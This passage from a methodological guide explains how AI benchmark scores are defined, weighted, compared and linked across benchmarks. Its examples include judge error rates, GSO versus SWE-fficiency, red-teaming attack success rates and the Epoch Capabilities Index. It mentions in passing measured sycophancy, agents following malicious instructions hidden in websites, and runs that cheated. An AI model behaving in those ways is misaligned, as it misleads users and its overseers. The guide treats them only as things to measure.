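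Two hundred random labels are too few to estimate the TPR reliably for rare events. If 2% of runs are harmful, the sample will contain only about four harmful ones. The evaluator can instead label all the runs that the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. An evaluator who can't afford any human labels can still publish the raw figure, but should call it "the share of runs that the judge marked as passes" rather than the system's accuracy.

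### When a deterministic grader is better

A deterministic grader applies a fixed rule, such as running software tests, comparing a number with the answer key or checking whether a booking exists in a database. It always gives the same output the same verdict, has no prompt to reword and costs very little to run. If a program can check the event directly, a deterministic grader is usually the better choice, and most of the protocol above becomes unnecessary.

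Graders that follow fixed rules can also make mistakes. Tests may reject a correct solution or accept a faulty one, and an extraction rule may miss a right answer in an unexpected format, as several did in the cybersecurity audit. These graders also have a TPR and an FPR, so a sample of human labels and the same correction are useful for them. Their mistakes are easier to fix than a judge's because someone can trace each one to a line of code.

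A judge is more suitable for tasks with many possible good answers, such as writing explanations or giving advice. Some evaluations need both a judge and tests. For a coding task, tests can check whether the program works while a judge rates its readability. Reporting the two results separately keeps the judge's errors out of the pass rate.

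## Check what must match before comparing two benchmarks

Each benchmark defines what its percentage is a share of, so a higher score on one benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a better system than a lower score on another. Suppose one system scores 60% on a coding benchmark and another system scores 50% on a different one. The 60% might be the share of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts passed most of the tests, and the 50% the share on which a single attempt passed all of them. In that case, the system with 50% may well be better at programming.

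If both systems are tested on both benchmarks under the same conditions, a reader can compare the systems within each benchmark without relating the two scales. Relating the scales becomes a problem when someone compares a score from one benchmark with a score from the other.

### Comparable estimands and valid measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that together make a comparison of two rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities that the rates are supposed to estimate. *Measurement validity* means that each rate measures its estimand. The earlier comparison of two-year with three-year survival lacks conceptual coherence. The scores of 46% and 60% that the judge gave two equally safe systems have matching estimands but lack measurement validity.

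Chouldechova and colleagues also give an example where the test questions are the problem. One benchmark has ten requests about political activities that are supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. The researchers found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Answering most of these requests is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

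To define an estimand, they specify what counts as success, which population of cases the rate describes, what conditions the system runs under, and how several attempts at one case are combined into a result. They reviewed published studies and found that the success rate was often defined ambiguously and that the released code often left out the calculation. Readers of such studies can't check whether two rates are comparable.

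For benchmarks in general, four things need to match. This list combines evidence from several fields and isn't an established standard:

| What must match | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Event definition | Grade the same outputs under both benchmarks' rules |
| Profile construction | Recalculate both scores with the same categories and weights |
| Regression denominators | Write both rates as fractions and apply them to the same counts |
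| Operating regime | Compare the settings one by one, including the number of attempts |

### Event definition

Two metrics with the same name may measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and their metric definitions. In one benchmark, "safety score" means the share of cases in which the model withholds information it isn't allowed to reveal. In another, it is a weighted measure of medical safety. Some refusal rates count refusals of harmful requests, so higher is better, while others count refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better. Solanke gives examples of these differences but doesn't measure how common they are.

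Sometimes one benchmark's score depends on a condition that another leaves out. NESSiE, a benchmark in the catalogue, has a joint metric that counts a success only when a model withholds forbidden information in one case and provides permitted information in a matching case. If a model succeeds in 90% of each kind of case, its joint score could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The same behaviour could therefore score 80% on the joint metric and 90% on a safety metric that counts only withholding.

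The difference can be larger for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of web tasks that reports both how often agents complete a task and how often they do so without breaking any safety policy. On average, the second rate is less than two thirds of the first.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat partial success. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited benchmarks in which an agent has to make existing software run faster. Each task comes with a reference solution. GSO, one of these benchmarks, counts a task as solved only if the agent's code works correctly and gains at least as much speed as the reference. A smaller improvement earns nothing. SWE-fficiency, another one, divides the agent's speedup on task $i$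 by the reference speedup to get a ratio $r_i$, and combines the ratios for all $N$ tasks with a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

A harmonic mean punishes very low values severely. Consider two invented agents on SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks. The careful agent reaches 90% of the reference speedup on every task. The ambitious agent matches the reference on 497 tasks but gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last one. Both rules can grade the same outputs:

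| Scoring rule | Careful agent | Ambitious agent |
|---|---|---|
| GSO's rule | 0% | 99.8% |
| SWE-fficiency's rule | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Each rule puts a different agent far ahead. Neither rule is wrong, since some users need the full speedup and others mainly want to avoid disasters.

An evaluator can test whether two benchmarks count the same event by grading perhaps 50 stored outputs under both benchmarks' scoring rules. The sample should include borderline cases, such as partly correct answers, correct answers with harmful side effects, and empty outputs, because the two rules often give the same result on clear passes and failures. Without stored outputs, the evaluator can write a few borderline cases by hand and run both benchmarks' scoring code on them.

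### Profile construction

Most headline scores combine several sub-scores, which together form the *result profile*. To turn a profile into a single number, someone has to choose the categories, decide whether to leave out small ones, put the sub-scores on the same scale, and give each a weight. If category $k$ has $n_k$ tasks and the system solves $c_k$ of them, the score is

$$S=\sum_k w_k\,g_k\!\left(\frac{c_k}{n_k}\right)$$

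where $g_k$ is any rescaling of the category's rate and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

Suppose the 400 tasks in the constructed example fall into three categories. System A is the original system with 228 passes, and system B is a competitor:

| Category | Tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 240 | 168 (70%) | 144 (60%) |
| New features | 120 | 48 (40%) | 54 (45%) |
| Database changes | 40 | 12 (30%) | 22 (55%) |
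| All | 400 | 228 (57.0%) | 220 (55.0%) |

*Weights.* If every task counts equally, A leads by 57.0% to 55.0%. If every category counts equally, B leads by 53.3% to 46.7%. In general, A leads whenever

$$10\,w_{\text{bugs}}>5\,w_{\text{features}}+25\,w_{\text{database}}$$

The right weights depend on what the score is for. A team that mostly fixes bugs should give bug-fix tasks a large weight, even if the benchmark contains few of them.

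*Minimum counts.* Evaluators sometimes leave out categories with few items because their rates are unreliable. For example, B's 55% on database changes comes from 40 tasks and has a 95% interval from about 40% to 70%. With equal category weights, one database task counts as much as six bug fixes. If the evaluator drops every category with fewer than 50 tasks, the equally weighted scores become 55.0% for A and 52.5% for B, so A is ahead again. Choosing the minimum before seeing the results prevents an evaluator from picking one that favours a particular system.

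*Categories.* When categories have equal weights, splitting one gives its tasks more influence on the overall score. If the evaluator splits the bug fixes into two categories of 120 tasks and each system's success rate is the same in both, B's lead shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.5.

*Rescaling.* Sub-scores may have different ranges, and lower may be better on some of them. A common adjustment for multiple-choice tests sets the score expected from guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 100. With four options per question, 62.5% correct becomes 50. With two options, 75% correct becomes 50. Other methods rescale relative to the best system tested, so a system's score depends on which others are included. If the best rate in each category counts as 100, B's equally weighted score in the example is 95.2. Adding a third system that solves 90% of the database changes, but does not have the best rate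 in any other category, lowers B's score to 82.3, although B's own results are the same.

With only 400 tasks, none of these leads would be statistically clear if the two systems' results were independent. A leaderboard would still rank one system above the other each time. Some combined scores in Solanke's catalogue weight all parts equally, some weight them by subject or difficulty, and one withholds credit from runs that cheated.

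To compare combined scores from two benchmarks, an evaluator needs the counts for every category. If the categories correspond, the evaluator can apply one set of weights to both benchmarks. If only some correspond, it is better to compare only those. Neither comparison is possible if a benchmark publishes only its overall score.

### Tests that give the model a user profile

In tests of personalised assistants, a "profile" is instead a description of a user that the evaluator gives the model so it can adapt its answers. How the evaluator builds and presents this description can change the results considerably.

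Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models the same questions under four conditions. The models received no information about the user, a written profile, passages from the user's earlier conversations, or both. The profiles had ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. One measure was whether a model brought irrelevant personal details into its answers. A judge rated this from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100, where 100 means no irrelevant details:

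| Model | No user information | Profile | Earlier conversations | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 26.5 | 99.3 | 33.8 | 64.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores almost perfectly when the test uses only earlier conversations and very poorly when it uses a profile. The average weights the four conditions equally, which is unlikely to match how people use an assistant. The condition without user information also raises every model's average, because the model has no personal details to bring in.

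In the same study, the weighting also changes which model looks better at resisting *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users too readily. GPT-5.4-mini has a slightly higher average than Qwen3-32B (64.1 against 62.4), but it scores much lower when the models have both a profile and earlier conversations (20.3 against 44.9). A developer whose assistant uses both should choose by the scores for that condition.

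Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, also measured irrelevant use of personal information, but the results look quite different. Their benchmark stores facts about a user as short "memories" and places between 4 and 16 of them in the model's instructions. The median failure rate of 18 models was 53%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 40% of the samples. Comparing this with the 99.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 might suggest that the newer model had almost solved the problem. But the two tests differ in at least three ways:

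- Wang and colleagues first let a routing step decide whether a question needs earlier conversations at all, and then supply the three most similar passages. PersistBench supplies all the stored memories every time.
- The PersistBench team used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. The failure rate therefore describes difficult cases and is not an estimate of how often users would see the problem.
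- PersistBench counts a sample as failed if any of three responses fails. For a model with a 53% failure rate, the rate per response could be anywhere from about 22%, if every sample had the same independent chance of failure, to 53%, if the three responses always agreed.

PersistBench tests *helpful* memory use with one response per sample, so even two failure rates within the same benchmark are defined differently.

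Further experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues show how much the choice of memories matters. Randomly swapping memories between samples cut failure rates by a factor of 2 to 12. The researchers also tried supplying only memories that met a minimum similarity to the question. As they raised that minimum from 0 to 60%, the average rate of irrelevant use fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A developer could therefore get a perfect score for avoiding irrelevant details by giving the model almost no memories. Failure rates stayed consistent across several system prompts and when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

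The way memories are presented can change the results. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of presenting the same memories. When a memory contradicted the evidence and appeared as plain text, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly followed the memory in 63% to 96% of cases, depending on which of three judges graded the answers. Adding an instruction not to let preferences override facts lowered the range to 31%–48%. The judges graded all 300 relevant answers in the plain-text condition but only 50 with the instruction, so the lower figures are less precise.

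Before comparing two tests of this kind, an evaluator should therefore check what information about the user the model receives, who or what selects it, and where it appears in the prompt.

### Regression denominators

Regression rates are especially easy to confuse, because benchmarks divide the number of losses by all tasks, by the tasks that used to pass, or by something else. A reader can sometimes convert one rate into another. Dividing the share of all tasks lost by the old version's pass rate gives the share of previously passing tasks that now fail. In the constructed example, this is 6.0%/57.0% = 10.5%.

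The conversion can change the order of two results. Suppose one update loses 4% of all tasks on a benchmark where the old version passed 40%, and another loses 6% on a benchmark where the old version passed 80%. The first update loses a smaller share of all tasks but a larger share of the tasks the old version passed, 10% compared with 7.5%.

If a publication doesn't give enough information to convert the scores, a reader can apply both definitions to the same made-up counts, as with the 100 runs earlier. If the results differ, the published scores shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

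This check is also useful for ordinary scores. Gemma-4 scored 100.0% on CTI-Bench's weakness-naming task and 9.5% on SecEval, but the first score is based on only two readable answers, while Berriche and colleagues calculated the second over all questions. SecEval's wording also led the model to give a single letter for a third of the questions that required several. Under the standardised pipeline, the model scored higher on SecEval (78.3%) than on the CTI-Bench task (70.9%).

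### Operating regimes and the number of attempts

A difference in harness, tools, token budget or reasoning effort can explain a gap between two scores, even on the same items. The number of attempts is especially important, because the success rate on a single attempt measures something different from the rate of at least one success in many attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine an example from red teaming, where the usual measure is the attack success rate. Despite its name, this is normally the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, so more attempts per request can raise it. In a study by Huang and colleagues (not the Huang who wrote about agent leaderboards), the researchers' own method had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an existing method on the same model.

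The two figures came from different ways of counting. For their own method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. For the existing method, the judge graded one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 0.89 as the share of requests with at least one success in 392 attempts. This is a simplification, since the judge graded only the selected response, but in their own experiments, grading only the selected response and checking for any success among all the responses gave fairly similar rates.

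The formula for the chance of at least one harmful step in a long run also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, so a request that almost always fails on a single attempt would almost always count as a success. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore doesn't show which method is more effective. A fairer comparison would give both methods 392 attempts per request.

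Repetition alone can produce a high success rate. On a set of 160 unmodified requests, a Llama 2 model had a published success rate of 31% with one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 responses per request and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. They used different sampling settings and a different judge, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole increase. Any method that gets 50 attempts per request should at least beat repeating the unmodified request 50 times.

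The average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for many attempts. Consider two sets of 100 requests, each with an average rate of 20%:

| Requests | One attempt | At least one success in 49 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| Each succeeds with a probability of 20% | 20% | Almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this. Across most sampling settings, the success rate for one response stayed at about 20%, while the rate for at least one success in 49 responses rose as sampling became more random. Some requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but more of them had a small chance instead of practically none, and small chances add up over 49 attempts.

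An evaluator with several stored runs per item can match another benchmark's smaller number of attempts. If $c$ of an item's $n$ runs succeeded, the probability that a random selection of $k$ runs contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model succeeds on an item in one of ten runs, its estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is 10% for $k=1$ and 50% for $k=5$. Averaging these estimates over all items gives the benchmark's score for $k$ attempts. You can't do this calculation if the published results show only whether any attempt succeeded.

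The right number of attempts depends on the purpose. The rate for one attempt suits a user who will act on the first answer. The rate for many attempts makes sense if someone can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running software tests, or if an attacker can keep trying.

### Two security benchmarks with similar tasks

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to rate how severe a vulnerability is and to identify the group behind an attack. One might expect them to rank models in much the same way. Berriche and colleagues tested this with ten models and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau-b. It is based on pairs of models, and if there are no ties, it is

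$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both tasks put in the same order, $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $n$ the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite ones give −1.

The result was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if there were no ties, the benchmarks ranked 16 pairs in opposite orders for severity and 17 for attribution. With so few models, neither value is clearly different from 0, the average for unrelated rankings.

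For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average error, so lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error to a score where higher is better. Anyone who overlooks this will read one of the rankings in reverse. The conversion can't reverse the order of two models, but it can tie them by giving both a score of zero. Any other disagreement between the rankings must come from something else, such as the questions, the extraction rules or the treatment of unreadable answers. For example, CTI-Bench's prompt asks for the final answer on the last line, but its script accepts the last answer in the right format anywhere in the response. These two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found an answer.

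AthenaBench marks attribution answers strictly as right or wrong, while CTI-Bench uses both the strict and the lenient rule described earlier. Results differed by up to 70 points across these three scoring methods. The benchmarks also use different questions, so the scoring rules may not explain the whole difference.

Standardising the pipelines moved nine of the ten models by at least three places on at least one benchmark. But that experiment compared each benchmark only with itself, so standardising wouldn't necessarily make CTI-Bench and AthenaBench agree.

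### Two coding benchmarks with different scoring rules

Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the scoring rule in their comparison of GSO and SWE-fficiency. Eight public submissions appear on both leaderboards. They all use the same agent software, OpenHands, with different models, so a change of agent software can't explain the disagreement. The last column below applies GSO's kind of rule to SWE-fficiency, using the published number of tasks on which each submission beat the reference. Ranks are in brackets:

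| Model | GSO, official | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, GSO-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 51.8% (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 52.0% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 42.6% (5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 47.2% (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 32.9% (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 37.1% (6) |
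| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 45.8% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 7.6% (8) |

The official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently. Five of these pairs involve GPT-5, which is seventh on one leaderboard and second on the other. Using GSO's rule for both benchmarks reduces the number of pairs ordered differently to 6. Chance could easily have decided the order of some pairs, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one task apart on GSO.

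Chen and colleagues also did the reverse and applied SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean to the GSO results. The disagreements rose from 9 to 11, so using the same rule on both benchmarks does not always improve agreement. A likely reason is that the harmonic mean depends heavily on a few very poor results. On SWE-fficiency, the worst 10 of 498 tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines a submission's score. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task accounts for a third of that sum. When two benchmarks have different tasks, a submission's worst results will differ between them, and a rule dominated by those results can then produce different rankings.

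Chen and colleagues accept that benchmark designers may want to penalize severe slowdowns, but the size of the penalty affects the ranking. When they raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one bad task could lower a submission's score much less, six of the eight submissions changed rank.

The operating regime also includes the machine that runs the tests. Chen and colleagues ran the reference solutions three times on each of four types of cloud computer. The solutions met their benchmark's own criteria in every run on 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, but on only 39 of GSO's 102. A submission's success on GSO may therefore depend on the computer as well as the code, so scores from different types of machine may not be comparable.

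### Matching does not make the items equally hard

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 34 points higher than GPT-5 on GSO and 6 points higher on SWE-fficiency. With GSO's rule, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 41.2% on GSO and GPT-5 scores 45.8% on SWE-fficiency. Someone who saw only these two figures would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 is slightly better at speeding up software, even though the event and the agent software are nearly the same for both scores.

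The comparison fails because the tasks aren't equally difficult. All eight submissions reach the reference less often on GSO than on SWE-fficiency. GPT-5's rates, for example, are 6.9% and 45.8%. The reference solutions on GSO may be harder to match, or the code may be harder to improve. The event, the profile, the denominators and the operating regime must match for a comparison to be meaningful, but matching them can't correct for differences in difficulty.

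The benchmarks may also measure different abilities. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks, which cover compliance with harmful requests, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents or websites, and the pursuit of goals at the expense of rules. They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. $W$ was 0.10, and random rankings would produce at least that much agreement 94% of the time.

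This doesn't mean any of the four benchmarks is faulty. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still follow instructions hidden in a website. Those scores should stay separate, since better matching wouldn't make them measure the same ability. If two benchmarks do measure the same ability, estimating how much harder one is requires systems tested on both or items that appear in both.

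## Decide whether a common scale can join different benchmarks

Several organisations publish single numbers that combine many benchmarks. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, draws on 41 benchmarks to place models on one scale of general capability. It can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common. If this works, a reader may reasonably question the advice not to compare unmatched scores, such as 60% on one benchmark and 50% on another.

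Whether a common scale can join different benchmarks depends on which of three operations produced the scores. *Rescaling* changes the units of one benchmark's scores, *averaging* combines the scores of several benchmarks, and *linking* uses systems or items that two benchmarks share to estimate how their scales relate. Only linking uses evidence about how much harder one benchmark is than another.

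### Rescaling and averaging

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, uses the adjustment for guessing from the previous section. If $s$ is the raw score and $g$ the score expected from guessing, the rescaled score is

$$100\times\frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

In Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* example, a score of 60% on GPQA, which has four options per question, becomes 46.7. A system that can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest will score $k+(1-k)g$ on average, and solving for $k$ gives the formula. The rescaled score therefore estimates the share of questions the system can answer without guessing. This assumes that the system never rules out some options and guesses among the others. The leaderboard also sets scores below chance to zero, which slightly favours guessing. On a test of 200 four-option questions,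 a system that only guesses would average about 1.6 instead of 0, because its below-chance results no longer offset its above-chance ones.

The formula adjusts only for the chance level, although Hugging Face says the method accounts for the varying difficulty of tasks. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 at medium effort scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. Guessing scores almost zero on both, so rescaling would leave the 62-point gap almost unchanged.

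Averaging assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Raw scores can break this assumption because guessing earns more points on some tests than on others. In Hugging Face's example for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, a model scores 70%, 40% and 60% on subtasks with two, five and three options. Rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, these become 40, 25 and 40, for an average of 35. Plain averages are also comparable only if every system takes every test. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, scores 74% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 averages 56% on two harder benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, so averaging whatever scores were available would rank Mixtral above GPT-5.

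### Linking through shared systems

GPT-4 can connect these results because it was tested on both benchmarks. It scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME is much harder. It also did better than Mixtral on GSM8K and far worse than GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME, which puts GPT-5 well ahead of Mixtral. This reasoning assumes that the same underlying ability determines the results on both benchmarks.

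Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the idea into the statistical model behind the ECI. Each AI model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. Together they give the predicted score:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

The curve is S-shaped. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and its score approaches 0% or 100% as the two move apart. The slope determines how quickly that happens. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

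| | Benchmark of difficulty 0 | Benchmark of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Capability 3 | 95% | 73% |
| Gain | 7 points | 23 points |

The system improved by the same amount in both columns, so equal gains in points do not represent equal progress.

To link two benchmarks, an evaluator uses the formula in reverse:

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=a(C-D)$$

The left-hand side is the score's *log-odds*. If one system scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1, the difficulties are 2 units apart. A second system that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 27% is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so its predicted score on the easy one is 73%. One shared system is enough only because the slopes are known. Estimating the slopes requires more shared systems, preferably with widely spread scores.

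Slopes can differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale:

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML and a model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI would be equally capable according to the index. Two benchmarks can therefore be equally difficult without their raw scores being comparable.

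Linking GSO and SWE-fficiency, the benchmarks of software speed from the previous section, can reverse a comparison between models. With scores computed under GSO's kind of rule, Claude Opus 4.6's 41.2% on GSO looked slightly worse than GPT-5's 45.8% on SWE-fficiency. But the six other models with scores on both benchmarks have log-odds that are on average 1.10 higher on SWE-fficiency. Assuming equal slopes, adding 1.10 to the log-odds of Claude's GSO score gives a predicted 68% on SWE-fficiency, well above GPT-5's 45.8%.

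The link puts the models in the correct order where the raw scores did not, but it is much less reliable for predicting the scores themselves. Claude scored 51.8% on SWE-fficiency, 16 points below the prediction. Used in the other direction, the link predicts 22% for GPT-5 on GSO, but GPT-5 scored 6.9%.

### From one link to an index

Ho and colleagues estimated all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores. These covered about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the scales.

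The data determine only relative positions. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The current version of the index gives a 90% interval for every other model, relative to those two. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, since scores near either end of the range are weak evidence of capability.

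The index has many of the same problems as the scores that go into it. Ho and colleagues ran some evaluations themselves under consistent conditions, but took others from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models. If a model had results under several settings, they used the highest, which tends to favour models with more attempts. They also used overall benchmark scores, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. As they point out, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without changing any questions or answers.

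### When two tests are interchangeable

Educational testing has a stricter standard for treating two scores as interchangeable, called *equating*. Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five requirements in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000). Applied to AI benchmarks, they are:

- *Same construct.* Both tests must measure the same ability. MMLU-Pro, for example, is more than a new edition of MMLU, because it changes the questions, the number of options and the amount of reasoning required.
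- *Equal reliability.* Both tests must be equally precise. For a system that scores 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.4 points on the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU.
- *Symmetry.* Converting a score from one test to the other and back must return the original score. Ordinary regression fails this requirement, because it pulls predictions towards the average in both directions.
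- *Equity.* It must make no difference to a test taker which test they take. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both score 0% on FrontierMath, but 32% and 4% on OTIS Mock AIME. No conversion of their FrontierMath scores could recover that difference.
- *Population invariance.* The conversion must be the same for every group of test takers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating images, while Gemini models tended towards the reverse. A conversion between these two benchmarks based on Claude models would be wrong for Gemini models.

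Symmetry is the easiest requirement to meet, since the ECI's curves work in both directions. Most pairs of AI benchmarks fail at least one of the other requirements, and many fail several. Linking two such benchmarks can still help estimate how their scales relate, but it doesn't make their scores interchangeable.

Two versions of the same benchmark should come closest to meeting the standard. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* tested this with seven systems that had results on both versions of METR's time horizon measure. If the new version had changed every result by the same factor, a line fitted to the logarithms of the new results against the old would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so when a result doubles on the old version, it grows to about 2.3 times its size on the new one. Someone who joined the two series with a single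 conversion factor would therefore see faster progress after the switch, even if the systems improved at the same rate.

The same audit compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro on six shared systems, and got a different slope for each way of expressing the scores:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (based on the bell curve) | 1.04 |
| Raw percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

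On the log-odds scale, the slope between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is about 1, so MMLU-Pro looks like the same test with constant extra difficulty. In raw percentages, a 10-point gain on MMLU goes with a gain of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. The log-odds result agrees with the ECI's formula, where this slope is the ratio of the two benchmarks' own slopes, but six systems are too few to confirm it. With that many systems, a departure from 1 would be reliably detected only if it were about 25% or more. The audit estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 shared systems for this pair and 31 for METR's two versions, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Developers planning a new version could arrange to run both the old and new versions on enough systems from across the whole range of scores.

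### Evidence for a common axis

A single scale makes sense only if models that score higher on one benchmark mostly score higher on the others too. Berriche and colleagues tested this in a cybersecurity audit using *principal component analysis*, which finds the combination of results that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. That combination, called the first component, accounted for 95.25% of the variance in the scores of ten models on 23 tasks. They conclude that most tasks separate strong from weak models along one dominant axis.

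A common axis can account for most of the variance in scores even when some of the benchmarks' rankings agree only weakly. Suppose the models' overall levels have a standard deviation of 18 points, and each task adds independent deviations with a standard deviation of 4 points. The common axis then accounts for about 95% of the variance, mostly because the best and worst models are so far apart. But if two models' overall levels are only one point apart, the better one will score lower on about 43% of tasks.

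The 95.25% may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Berriche and colleagues describe a matrix of 23 tasks by ten models with standardised columns. If the columns are the models, as this order suggests, the component mainly shows that the same tasks are hard for different models. A common scale requires this, but it also requires different tasks to rank the models in the same way, which the component doesn't establish.

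Predicting results on unseen benchmarks is a more direct test. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the models by ability estimated from the rest, and compared that ranking with the actual ranking on each withheld benchmark. The table gives the average Spearman correlation. The stricter test includes only models with at least three scores from a selected suite of ten benchmarks, while the broader test requires only one.

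| Method | Evidence | Stricter test | Broader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging standardised scores | All benchmarks | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Linking with equal weights | Ten selected benchmarks | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| Linking with equal weights | All benchmarks | 0.840 | 0.799 |
| Linking with Lin and Lin's weights | All benchmarks | 0.839 | 0.802 |

The correlations of around 0.8 are good evidence for a broad common ability. Using all benchmarks instead of ten raised the correlation for Lin and Lin's method by about 0.035 in both tests, so discarding older or easier benchmarks loses useful information. Linking did slightly better than averaging, particularly in the broader test, where models have less evidence in common.

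Lin and Lin's weights reduce the influence of benchmarks with similar descriptions. They hardly affected the predictions, but they made the ranking less sensitive to duplicates. When the researchers added copies of existing benchmarks and their scores, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with these weights and 1.95 places with equal weights. Equal weights could do better when models had reported scores on different subsets of a group of similar benchmarks. Calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks with reported scores for that model, removed this problem in their tests.

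These results support ranking models on a common scale, but they provide little evidence about the distances between models. A simpler method that fits a straight line for each benchmark, instead of an S-shaped curve, did at least as well, with correlations of 0.849 and 0.815. The S-shape determines how many units apart two models are, and a test based on rankings can't show whether that shape is right.

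### The Y-axis problem

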